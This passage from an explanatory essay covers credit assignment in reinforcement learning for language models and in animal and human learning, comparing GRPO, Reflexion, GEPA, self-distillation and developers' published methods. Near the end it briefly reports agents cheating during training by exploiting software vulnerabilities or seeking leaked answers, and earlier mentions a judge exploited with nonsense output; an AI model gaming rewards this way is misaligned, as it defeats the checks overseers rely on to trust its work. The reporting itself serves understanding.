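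The argument that a check is needed is convincing. Karpathy's learned judge gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh", and a comparison with the correct answers would have exposed the problem. But the check doesn't have to be evolution. A developer can test a model on problems with known answers and stop the training run, and in AlphaGo Zero a new network became the source of games only if it beat the old one. The final result must also be hard to fake or hide, as a company's bankruptcy is, because a model can learn to pass a badly written test.

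Selection also needs accurate copying. Gwern observes that companies vary and fail, yet improve slowly because a successful company can't reproduce itself exactly. Neural networks can be copied exactly. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes selection among whole training runs, in which the program replaces some runs and changes their settings during training. On a set of puzzles, the best member of a population of 16 scored 81.0%, and the best member of a population of 8 scored 79.4%. The larger population had more chances of a lucky score.

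Selection among companies doesn't help the founder much either. Investors can learn from thousands of startups which kinds tend to survive, but she still doesn't know why hers failed.

### Writing down what went wrong

Reflexion, a method Noah Shinn and colleagues presented in 2023, has a language model review its own failed attempts, which is closer to what the founder does. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and its result, then writes a short note about its mistake. The note is added to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights don't change, so it learns only through these notes.

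Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used written reviews to find instructions that work across many similar tasks. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and repeats this loop:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool, favouring prompts that do best on at least one validation problem. This keeps a prompt that solves an unusual problem even if its average score is lower.
2. It runs the system on a few tasks and records the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
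3. A language model reads the record, works out which instructions led to success or failure, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The system tries the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score improves, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on the validation problems.

One of the systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt for the second search was only a request for a query. GEPA wrote a prompt that includes a warning against rephrasing the question and instructions for finding missing information. For example, if the question is about the population of a region and the first search found only a small parish within it, the second search should be about the region. This is strategy-level credit because the lesson is about how to search rather than about one bad query.

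Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks covering maths, following instructions, answering questions from several documents, checking claims and protecting private information. With an 8B model, GEPA scored 6% higher on average and up to 20% higher. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer.

This is strong evidence that a system can learn more per attempt from a written record than from a single score. It doesn't show that GEPA would still outperform GRPO if the comparison allowed more attempts. Agrawal and colleagues noted that other projects run GRPO with up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

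GEPA also relies less on correct diagnosis than its description suggests. When a system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn, so the model may have to attribute a failure to a prompt that didn't cause it. GEPA then retests each rewrite in step 4 and discards those that don't help. In Gwern's terms, the written diagnosis is the fast inner process and the retest is the slower check.

### Turning feedback into a target for each token

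A prompt can hold only a limited number of lessons. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores them in the model's weights instead, using the same model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question normally. The teacher is then given the question together with feedback, such as an error message or another attempt that succeeded, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer.

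credit for a token = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

A token gets negative credit if it looks worse after the feedback, and no credit if it looks equally good. The method also calculates credit for the alternatives to each token the student wrote, so it can show what should have come next. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the model learns to avoid the mistake even when it hasn't seen the feedback.

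The teacher never writes out a diagnosis. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a program that listed the numbers from 1 to n and received feedback to leave out n. With that feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities fell at the error and hardly changed elsewhere.

On a set of competitive programming problems, self-distillation raised the final accuracy of Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested it on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. For these tasks, they used a successful attempt as feedback for the failed ones. After five hours of training, self-distillation led in seven of ten comparisons. GRPO led in the other three, including both on biology.

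### One failed program under each method

Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. It makes eight attempts. Six of the programs divide the sum by the length without checking whether the list is empty, so they crash on a test with an empty list. The other two check first and pass.

| Method | What it learns from | What it changes |
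|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Every token gets −0.58 in the six failures and +1.73 in the two successes | The weights. The division appears in all eight programs, so its credits cancel, while the check gets +1.73 twice |
| Evolution | The number of programs that each variant of the network gets right | Every weight slightly, towards the variants that passed more tests |
| Reflexion | The failed program and the error message | The prompt for the next attempt, which now includes a note to check for an empty list |
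| GEPA | Several programs with their errors | The prompt for all programming tasks, perhaps with a rule to handle empty inputs first, if that rule improves the score |
| Self-distillation | Each failed program, reread beside a successful one | The weights, mainly at the point where the program should have checked the list |

For self-distillation, suppose the student starts the body of the program with "return" 75% of the time and "if" 25% of the time. The teacher, which is shown a correct program, gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%. The credit is then log(0.10/0.75) = −2.0 for "return" and log(0.90/0.25) = +1.3 for "if".

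The methods differ more if all eight programs crash. GRPO then learns nothing. Reflexion, GEPA and self-distillation can still use the error message, which identifies the line and the division by zero. Evolution can learn only if some variants do better than others, on this task or on other tasks in the batch.

### How close this comes to human learning

In a written review, the model looks back at an attempt and judges its parts, which seems to be what Karpathy found missing from reinforcement learning. The model can also learn from one failure, as a person can. But the programming example is an easy case, because the error message almost identifies the problem and the model can rerun the test within seconds.

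A model can explain an outcome just as confidently when the record doesn't contain the cause, as in the earlier example of the server with an unrecorded warning light. Zhang therefore treats a model's judgement of a step as a prediction until someone checks it by changing the step or continuing from it. GEPA's retest checks whether the new prompt helps, but a prompt can help even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

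Whether the learning lasts depends on where the method stores it. Reflexion and GEPA store it in text and leave the model unchanged, so the model performs as before without that text. Self-distillation and evolution store it in the weights, but evolution may damage older skills.

Zheng and colleagues compared changing a model's weights through evolution with giving it written instructions, which Trace2Skill produced from recorded attempts. On 165 web-browsing tasks, a 27B model succeeded 29.5% of the time at first, 33.9% with the instructions, 36.2% after evolution and 36.4% with both. The instructions alone produced much of the gain, but they added almost nothing after evolution. On a new maths competition, written instructions lowered a 4B model's score from 55.8% to 50.8%, while evolution raised it to 70.8%. The drop may be chance, since the competition had only 30 problems, but lessons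 from one set of problems can also be bad advice for another.

Written review is limited because models, like people, often can't explain their failures. In self-distillation, the teacher has no information that the student lacks if the only feedback is "wrong" and no attempt has succeeded. But written feedback can help before the first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested self-distillation on programming problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. When they updated the model between attempts at the same problem, it needed only a third as many attempts to be as likely to find a solution as a model without updates. Self-distillation helped larger models more, which suggests that weaker models are worse at recognising their own mistakes.

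Evolution doesn't require the model to understand why it failed. When Qiu and colleagues trained models on Countdown, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 14.4% with evolution and only 0.3% with PPO or GRPO. Random changes to the weights sometimes made the model slightly better, and evolution could build on those changes without anyone knowing why they helped.

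## How people and animals assign credit

Karpathy argued against equal credit partly by saying that a person would review a solution and pick out the parts that went well. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested simpler versions of this claim, mostly with quick choices repeated many times. Their experiments suggest that monkeys and people usually credit the choice that earned a reward, but also give some credit to other choices made around the same time.

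### Monkeys that rewarded the wrong choice

In *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010) had six macaques choose among three images on a touchscreen. Each image had its own chance of producing a reward. These chances drifted over a session of 300 choices, and about halfway through, a different image became the most likely to produce a reward. The researchers then removed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the area of the brain just above the eyes, from three of the monkeys and did not operate on the other three.

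Before the operation, all six monkeys quickly found the best image, and they found the new best image after the change. After the operation, the three lesioned monkeys did about as well as the others in the first half of a session but failed to settle on the new best image in the second. They were 1.6 to 4.7 times as likely to switch images from one choice to the next as they had been before the operation. This is the opposite of what some earlier researchers thought, which was that animals with this damage can't stop making a choice that used to be rewarded.

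Walton and colleagues analysed which past events influenced each choice. The lesion greatly weakened the link between a choice and its own result. It left intact the looser links between a reward and earlier choices, and between a choice and earlier rewards.

Suppose a monkey chooses image A four times, then tries image B and gets a reward. If credit for the reward spreads to earlier choices, each might get 70% as much as the choice after it.

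| Image | Specific credit | Spread credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, chosen four times | 0 | 0.70 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 = 1.77 |
| B, chosen last | 1 | 1 |
| C, not chosen | 0 | 0 |

When credit spreads, a reward for B makes A look better. The lesioned monkeys behaved as if this happened. After a long run of A, they were less likely to choose B again if it had just earned a reward than if it hadn't, and the effect grew with the length of the run. A reward for B also made them less likely to pick C, as it did in the healthy monkeys, so they weren't choosing at random.

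The monkeys also credited rewards to choices they made afterwards. If a monkey had recently been rewarded for choosing A and then switched to B, it was more likely to stay with B. A training method that treats a whole answer as one action can make the same mistake.

Spreading credit across recent choices works well enough when an animal keeps making the same choice, because most of the credit then goes to that choice. This explains why the lesioned monkeys did well in the first half of the session. Spreading credit works badly when recent choices are mixed, as they are when an animal has to search for a new best option.

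The researchers tested this explanation with sessions of 150 choices in which each image's chance of reward stayed the same. When rewards were fairly common, the lesioned monkeys found the best image as quickly as the healthy ones. When every image produced a reward half as often, the lesioned monkeys took longer to find the best one and made fewer good choices than the healthy monkeys in the first 75 trials. In the last 75, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

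As with equal credit, the misplaced credit is mostly noise, which more trials reduce. The lesioned monkeys could therefore catch up when nothing changed, but the 150 trials after a change were too few. But with only three animals in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference at the end.

### Later evidence for two kinds of learning

Later work supports the distinction between specific and spread credit but differs on where the brain assigns specific credit. Walton and colleagues described the lesions as centred on areas 11 and 13. According to the review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* (2022), the critical region lies further to the side, in area 47/12o. Disrupting that area with focused ultrasound has a similar effect to a lesion. Monkeys then repeat whatever they were doing when rewards were plentiful, even if that choice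 hadn't earned the rewards.

Brain scans of healthy macaques support the same conclusion. *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning* (Chau, Sallet and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether a monkey would stay with a choice after a win and change after a loss. The amygdala, a deeper structure involved in emotion, also responded to rewards that were irrelevant to the choice.

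People seem to use both kinds of learning too. *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (2016) describes two brain-scanning experiments in which people mostly credited the choice that caused the reward, but also showed signs of learning from rewards their choices hadn't caused. *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* (2023) reports that the two kinds develop differently during adolescence. It also reanalyses data from Walton's monkeys, so that part isn't an independent replication.

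In most of these experiments, each choice had its own result. In *Neural Correlates of Temporal Credit Assignment in the Parietal Lobe* (2014), monkeys made a sequence of choices that led to a final reward, which comes closer to the problem of one reward at the end of an episode. The monkeys learned more from the steps that mattered, and this didn't depend simply on how close a step was to the reward. Michie's matchbox machine, by contrast, could only give later moves more credit, whether or not they mattered more.

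### Thorndike's spread of effect

The idea that credit spreads is much older than these experiments. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had proposed that a satisfying result strengthens the behaviour that led to it. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) describes how he later tested whether this happens automatically. He read people a long list of words, and they answered each word with a number from 1 to 10. He arbitrarily called one answer "right" and the surrounding answers "wrong".

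In 1933, Thorndike reported that when people went through a list again, they tended to repeat "wrong" answers that had been near a "right" one in the list, whether before or after it. He called this the spread of effect and considered it the most significant finding of his career.

Hearst concludes that later research confirmed the effect for answers just after the rewarded one but not for answers just before it. The effect therefore gives little support to the idea that people spread credit back over the decisions that led to a success. The evidence from monkeys is stronger, because the healthy monkeys in Walton's study did show a small backward effect.

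The usual explanation is that people confuse neighbouring positions on the list. If so, other answers get credit because their positions are similar, not because the learner thinks they caused the success. Thorndike had believed he could rule this explanation out.

Thorndike also found that "right" made people repeat an answer, while "wrong" hardly discouraged them, and he concluded that punishment does little. But if all ten numbers are equally likely, "right" identifies the correct one and provides about 3.3 bits of information, while "wrong" rules out only one and provides about 0.15 bits. The weak response to "wrong" may therefore be due more to his task than to how people learn from failure.

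Another of his experiments bears on whether people must deliberately review their choices to assign credit. People were asked to pick the card with the longer lines, although the lines were equal. The experimenter said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot. People got better at choosing the cards with inkblots, even when they insisted they were judging only the lines. This suggests that a person can credit a feature without consciously identifying it. Hearst notes, however, that it is hard to establish what people were aware of, and that researchers now doubt many results of this kind.

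### Regret about the option not chosen

Regret, in roughly its everyday sense, is the unpleasant feeling of knowing that a different choice would have turned out better. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people learn from it. The study compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and three with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

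In each round, participants chose between two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two of four possible results (winning 200 francs, winning 50, losing 50 or losing 200), and the size of each sector showed the probability of its result. In some rounds, participants saw only where their own wheel stopped. In others, they also saw the result of the wheel they had rejected. After each round, they rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy).

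Healthy people who lost 50 felt bad if the other wheel would have won them 200, but roughly neutral if it would have lost them 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel would have won them more. The five orbitofrontal patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result didn't affect their ratings, although the experimenter checked that they had noticed it. The other three patients reacted like healthy people.

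The groups also chose differently. Healthy people gained 367 francs on average and earned most of it in the rounds where they saw both results. The orbitofrontal patients lost 110 francs and did no better when they saw both results.

The difference in earnings is weaker evidence for the value of regret than it looks. Camille and colleagues wanted people to have enough bad results to regret, so they arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often on average than the other one. The patients mostly followed the expected values, which is normally a sensible strategy.

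The regret people feel differs from the regret that poker programs calculate. For example, Camille and colleagues modelled anticipated regret by comparing each wheel's worst result with the other wheel's best result.

| | Wheel 1 | Wheel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | Wins 200 (20% chance) | Wins 50 (80% chance) |
| Bad result | Loses 50 (80% chance) | Loses 50 (20% chance) |
| Expected value | 0 | +30 |
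| Largest possible regret after choosing it | 100 | 250 |

Regret can make human choices worse as well as better. With the published coefficients, the model predicts that healthy people would choose wheel 1 about 63% of the time and the patients about 43%. Healthy people are drawn to wheel 1, the worse wheel, because they would hate to miss the 200, even though they are unlikely to win it. Regret matching, the rule that poker programs build on, would move towards wheel 2 because that wheel earns 30 more per round on average.

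Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, scanned the brains of 15 healthy volunteers during a similar task with 192 rounds. The wheels showed the true probabilities. The participant chose a wheel in half the rounds, and the computer chose in the other half. As participants gained experience during the session, a larger proportion of their choices avoided regret. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex increased with the size of the regret, and the same region became active again just before later choices.

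Part of the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, responded differently to wins and losses only when participants had made the choice themselves. This suggests that the brain treats a result differently when the person was responsible for it. But scans alone can't show that this activity caused learning.

Nicolle, Bach and colleagues (2011) found in *A Role for the Striatum in Regret-related Choice Repetition* that people tended to repeat choices they had cause to regret, but only early in the task. The researchers compared this to a gambler chasing losses.

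Later studies support a link between regret and the orbitofrontal cortex, but they also link regret to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021) reports that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex changed people's regret. *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* (2015) found that people with damage to the cerebellum had a problem with regret but felt joy and disappointment normally.

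### Learning from missed gains

People can also learn how much to risk from gains they missed. In *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (2007), Terry Lohrenz and colleagues had 54 people play an investment game. In each round, players chose how much to bet and then saw how the market had moved. If a player bet 40% of their money and the market rose by 10%, they gained 4% but would have gained 10% by betting everything. The missed 6% is a *fictive* learning signal, the difference between what the player got and what they could have got.

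These signals strongly predicted how people changed their next bets and matched activity in brain areas that receive dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The comparison was easy in this task because anyone who knew how the market had moved could work out what any other bet would have earned.

Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, used the same kind of game to test whether learning from missed gains is separate from learning from gains received. Some participants used reappraisal, which means changing how one thinks about an event to reduce its emotional effect. This weakened the influence of missed gains on their bets, but not the influence of *reward prediction errors*, the differences between the reward received and the reward expected. People can therefore weaken one kind of learning without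 weakening the other.

A brain can also register a missed gain without using it. Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008), in *Smokers' brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, reported this in smokers playing the investment game. So finding the signal in a brain scan doesn't show that a person learns from it.

### Blaming the choice or the execution

A tennis player who hits a ball into the net may have chosen the wrong shot or played the right one badly. McDougle, Boggess and colleagues (2016), in *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning*, tested how people tell these failures apart. Participants repeatedly chose between two targets with the same expected reward. One paid more often, and the other paid larger amounts.

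The first experiment had three groups of 20 people. The first group chose a target by pressing a key and was told that it had no control over whether the target paid. The second reached for the target and saw a cursor land on it or beside it. The third reached without seeing a cursor. The researchers had decided the results for all three groups in advance, and sometimes moved the cursor to make a good reach look like a miss.

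People who pressed keys preferred the target that paid more often. People who saw the cursor miss preferred the target with larger rewards. The third group had no clear preference. McDougle and colleagues explained this with a model that learns at different rates after hits and misses:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose a target has a value of 50 and then gives no reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, its value falls to 25. With a rate of 0.1, it falls only to 45, because the learner blames most of the failure on the movement. The best-fitting model for the group that saw the cursor had a low learning rate after misses.

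This kind of credit keeps learners from blaming a sound plan for poor execution, but it can also make them overvalue targets they often miss. If one target gives a reward of 100 on 30% of attempts and another gives 40 on 75%, both average 30 per attempt. A learner who ignores all the misses will value them at 100 and 40. Those values are useful if practice will soon make the misses rare, and misleading otherwise.

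It isn't clear how people make this distinction. In a second experiment with four groups of ten, McDougle and colleagues told some people that they controlled the results and others that they did not. The instructions made no significant difference to their preferences, which suggests that the process is automatic. People with degeneration of the cerebellum, which helps to correct movements, didn't change their preferences when they reached instead of pressing keys.

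But in a follow-up, *Credit assignment in a motor decision making task* (2018), Parvin, McDougle and colleagues attributed the effect to people's sense of control rather than to the brain's signal that a movement had missed. This contradicts the earlier explanation but not the finding that people discount some failures of execution.

*Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* (2022) discusses the idea that after a successful movement, people may credit the part they varied on purpose and ignore random variation in their muscles. People with cerebellar degeneration learned more slowly, as if they attributed too much of the variation to chance.

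There is less evidence for credit at the level of subgoals. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024) cites research that found brain signals for reaching a subgoal that are separate from the signals for reward. Someone who finds the right key while trying to open a safe could learn from that before knowing whether the safe contains anything. This is similar to learning from the subgoals that Minsky and Newell wanted. It rewards progress within a plan, but the research doesn't show that the brain compares whole plans.

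### From brains to other learners

The lesion experiments are the best evidence that specific credit matters, because learning got worse when the lesions removed it. Learning suffered most when rewards were rare or the best choice changed, so specific credit is especially valuable to an animal that has to learn from few trials. A program that can play millions of games under fixed rules needs it much less.

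A lesion also shows only what one kind of brain needs. The monkeys lost part of a system that had developed to work as a whole, and nothing replaced it, whereas an engineer can design a different system from the start.

The experiments are also very different from the founder's situation. Camille's participants saw what the other wheel would have paid, and Lohrenz's could calculate what a larger bet would have earned. The founder has to imagine the company she would have built with a different product, and none of these experiments tested how accurately people can imagine such alternatives after one long attempt.

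## What developers' published training methods and recent progress show

AI developers have a practical reason to improve credit assignment, because long attempts by large models are expensive. They describe their chosen methods in technical reports, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download. During reinforcement learning, most developers of these models give one score to a whole attempt. Several then add a final stage in which other models score every token.

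### DeepSeek's and Moonshot's arguments from January 2025

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without first imitating worked solutions. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for using the required format, and the training algorithm, GRPO, gave every token in an answer the same credit. The model's accuracy on a single attempt at problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

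DeepSeek's researchers had also tried process rewards and gave three reasons for abandoning them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to judge whether a step was right, because automatic labels were unreliable and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. Their third reason was that a model learns to exploit the judge, a problem Karpathy later described. The second reason has some independent support. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which automatic labels based on sampled continuations were often worse than human labels.

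The researchers also failed to get good results with the tree search that AlphaGo uses. Text has far more possible continuations than a Go position, so they limited how many the search could explore at each point, but this could leave the model stuck on a poor solution. They also couldn't train a good enough value function to guide the search. They published no measurements of these failures and said the failures didn't prove that the methods can't work.

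Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, argued against value functions on principle in its Kimi k1.5 report, published the same month. A value function would penalise a flawed step because the step makes success less likely. But Moonshot wanted the model to learn from trial and error, including how to notice a mistake and recover. If only the final answer counts, the model can be rewarded for an attempt that goes wrong and then recovers.

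On average, equal credit discourages a flawed step as much as an accurate value function does, so the argument is weaker than it looks. For example, if a model takes a correct step half the time and a flawed one the other half, and succeeds in 90% of attempts after the correct step and 50% after the flawed one, its average is 70%. With equal credit, the flawed step gets +0.30 when the model recovers and −0.70 when it doesn't, which averages −0.20. An accurate value function gives it −0.20 every time. Both methods also reward the later step in which the model notices its mistake.

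Moonshot's argument works better against a process reward that penalises every error, because such a reward treats an easily repaired mistake the same as one that ruins the attempt. The argument also works against an inaccurate value function that underestimates how often the model recovers.

### Sutskever's case for value functions

In the November 2025 interview, Patel similarly objected that a model might not be able to learn which unfinished lines of reasoning are promising, because there are so many possible ones and programmers often pursue a wrong idea before they find the right one. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He accepted that the task might be difficult, but he expected developers to use value functions in future if they weren't already.

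He also suggested that emotions serve people as a kind of value function. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made bad financial decisions. This case has the same limitation as Camille's study of patients, because brain damage can remove more than one ability.

Sutskever gave no experimental evidence that value functions would help language models. His claim that they mainly save time also fits DeepSeek's results. R1-Zero learned a great deal without a value function, but nobody knows how much sooner it would have learned the same things with a good one.

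### What the 2026 reports describe

Equal credit was still the usual choice in 2026. Yang and colleagues found that methods without a learned value function dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods assign credit from the full result of an attempt rather than from changes in an estimate along the way. They considered the alternatives underexplored but didn't claim that all of them would work better.

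*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning and for agents. In the reasoning stage, the model answers each problem 32 times, and GRPO calculates credit from which answers pass and which fail. In the agent stage, the credit for a whole attempt is its reward minus the average reward across attempts at the same task.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach. The developers used GRPO to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming. When a program couldn't check the result, a language model scored the attempt against a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later, smaller model, describes no new training algorithm.

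Both DeepSeek reports and the GLM-5 report also describe a final stage called *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and teacher models score each token. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of training with a teacher for each field. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, describes using it to merge twelve specialist models.

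By contrast, *T1* (2026) reports using PPO and a learned value function to train an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal.

| Model | Training stage | What gets its own credit | Where the credit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | Each answer | A check of the final answer |
| Kimi k1.5 | Reinforcement learning | Each answer | A check of the final answer |
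| GLM-5 | Reasoning | Each answer | Pass or fail, compared with 31 other answers |
| GLM-5 | Agent tasks | Each attempt | Reward compared with other attempts |
| GLM-5 | Final stage | Each token | Teachers, which are earlier versions of the model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialist training | Each answer | Programs, or a language model with written criteria |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Final stage | Each token | More than ten specialist teachers |
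| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Reinforcement learning | Each answer | Reward compared with other answers |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Merging of specialists | Each token | A specialist teacher for each field |
| T1 | Reinforcement learning | Each action | Result compared with a learned value function's prediction |

### Credit from a teacher model

Distillation calculates credit in the same way as self-distillation, except that the teacher is a different model instead of the same model with extra feedback. The credit for a token is log(teacher's probability / student's probability). When the student chooses a token in a solution, the credit is positive if the teacher gives that token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if the teacher gives it a lower one.

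| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multiply" | 50% | 10% | −1.6 |
| "divide" | 25% | 80% | +1.2 |
| "add" | 25% | 10% | −0.9 |

GLM-5's developers gave the student credit only for the word it wrote. If the student wrote "multiply", it learned that this was a poor choice but not that "divide" was the best one. DeepSeek-V4's developers found this version noisy and often unstable, so they compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible word.

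A teacher can score each token, but it doesn't identify which decision caused the result. It scores "divide" higher because of its earlier training, which for most of these teachers included reinforcement learning that gave every token in an answer equal credit. Distillation therefore passes on skills that the teacher has already learned, which takes much less compute than finding them by trial and error. GLM-5's developers needed only one answer per prompt at this stage because they used the teacher's scores instead of comparing several answers.

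*GLM-5* uses distillation to restore skills that the model lost in later stages of training, and *DeepSeek-V4* uses it to combine specialists in one model. Neither uses it to fix a failure of equal credit. The MiMo-V2-Flash student matched or beat its best teacher in most fields, so combining skills through distillation works well. But these results don't show that a student can go far beyond its teachers, and developers still have to train the first teacher without a teacher.

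### Why learned value functions are still rare

*T1* shows that training a value function can take a lot of work. The developers used a second network, as large as the agent, to predict results, and trained it on a full pass through about 15,000 tasks before updating the agent.

They also had to find a suitable learning rate for the value function. They measured its predictions by *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In early runs with a 27B model, the value function's learning rate was 10 times the agent's and its explained variance was −39, meaning its errors had about 40 times the variance of the results it was predicting. When the learning rate was raised to 20 times the agent's, explained variance rose to +0.11.

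T1's settings also limit the harm from bad predictions. Ignoring any rewards along the way, each action's credit is the final result minus the result predicted just before the action. Suppose a good action raises the predicted chance of success from 40% to 90%. If the attempt succeeds, that action gets +0.6 and the next one gets +0.1. If it fails because of a later mistake, they get −0.4 and −0.9. The credit still depends partly on luck, but prediction errors only add noise, as with any baseline. Using the change in prediction instead would have given the good action +0.5 in both cases, but only if the predictions were accurate.

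Value functions are also least reliable early in an attempt, when a good estimate would be most useful. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested PPO's value functions on ALFWorld and WebShop. Their predictions were less accurate further from the end of an attempt, and in the earliest part they were hardly better than chance at picking the better of two actions. Their errors also stopped shrinking during training and then grew again.

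These results somewhat support DeepSeek's caution, but they don't refute Sutskever, who expected good value functions to be hard to train. A value function may also be worth training for long agent tasks even if it isn't for maths problems. T1's developers used one to train an agent.

### Credit decisions outside the learning rule

Developers who give every part of an attempt equal credit still judge parts individually before applying the learning rule. When GLM-5's developers trained the model to imitate recorded attempts, they kept the mistakes in the text but did not train the model to produce them. If a recorded solution contains a wrong calculation followed by a correction, the model learns to write the correction but not the mistake. This teaches recovery from errors, which Moonshot wanted, without rewarding the errors, but someone has to find them first.

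They also separated the agent's failures from those of its environment. The simulated computers in which coding agents work sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. The developers recorded why each attempt failed and excluded those that failed because of such crashes. If more than half of a group's attempts remained, they filled the gaps with copies of valid ones. Otherwise, they discarded the group. When an agent itself crashed the computer, for example by deleting essential files, DeepSeek's developers counted the attempt as a failure. Both teams tried to identify the cause of a failure, but only for whole attempts.

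DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also learned to work at different levels of effort, set by a number in the prompt. The developers compared each answer only with others at the same level. Suppose one of four low-effort answers succeeds and three of four high-effort answers do. Ignoring the penalty for length, the successful low-effort answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each successful high-effort answer gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. If the developers compared all eight together, every success would get +0.5. The separate comparison removes the effect of a setting that the model didn't choose, much as GiGPO removes the effect of an agent's starting position.

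The choice of training tasks can matter even more. DeepSeek collected its models' failed attempts at employees' real work, rebuilt the tools and conditions, and had the model practise the same kinds of tasks. So people and programs do some of the review that Karpathy found missing, by identifying situations the model handles badly. The model then learns what to do in them through ordinary reinforcement learning.

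Agents sometimes succeed at these tasks by cheating. DeepSeek's developers frequently saw agents try to cheat during training. Some exploited software vulnerabilities or tried to get leaked answers from services that supply software packages. The developers didn't blame rewards based only on the final result, but when cheating earns such a reward, giving every step equal credit reinforces the cheating along with the rest of the attempt.

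DeepSeek attributed "essentially all" of the gains from this model's post-training to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks and environments, because the training algorithm hadn't changed. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, Karpathy had already thought that the main challenge for training in interactive environments was to build a large and varied set of them.

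This is strong evidence that training with equal credit could still improve models in 2026. It is weaker evidence that finer credit would have added little, because DeepSeek didn't report training the same model on the same tasks with a finer method. DeepSeek's conclusion that data now brings a higher return than new algorithms is a judgement from experience.

### Longer tasks since 2025

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than before. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

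These figures aren't exactly comparable. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the result for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. METR said its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. But a 20% error is small compared with the 16-fold difference between 60 minutes and 16 hours.

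The published evidence isn't enough to conclude firmly that models learned these long tasks without strategy-level credit, partly because the task results and the detailed training methods come from different systems. The horizons above are for Anthropic's models, and Anthropic hasn't published how it assigns credit when it trains them. The detailed training methods come mostly from Chinese developers of open-weight models.

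DeepSeek's results narrow this gap a little. The company reported that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on several tests of agents, though not on those that need expert scientific knowledge. If so, reaching that level doesn't require a secret method of credit assignment. But the company chose the tests and reported the scores itself.

A model's time horizon can also grow without longer training episodes. A model might learn to read code, find errors and run tests in short tasks, and then combine these skills in a task that would take a person all day. Training would then never have assigned equal credit across a whole day's decisions.

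Pre-training can also supply planning skills. GLM-5's training text included about 10 million reported software problems, each paired with the change programmers made in response. Many of these pairs record how a person traced a failure to its cause. A model that learns to predict them can pick up some of the results of human credit assignment before it receives any reward.

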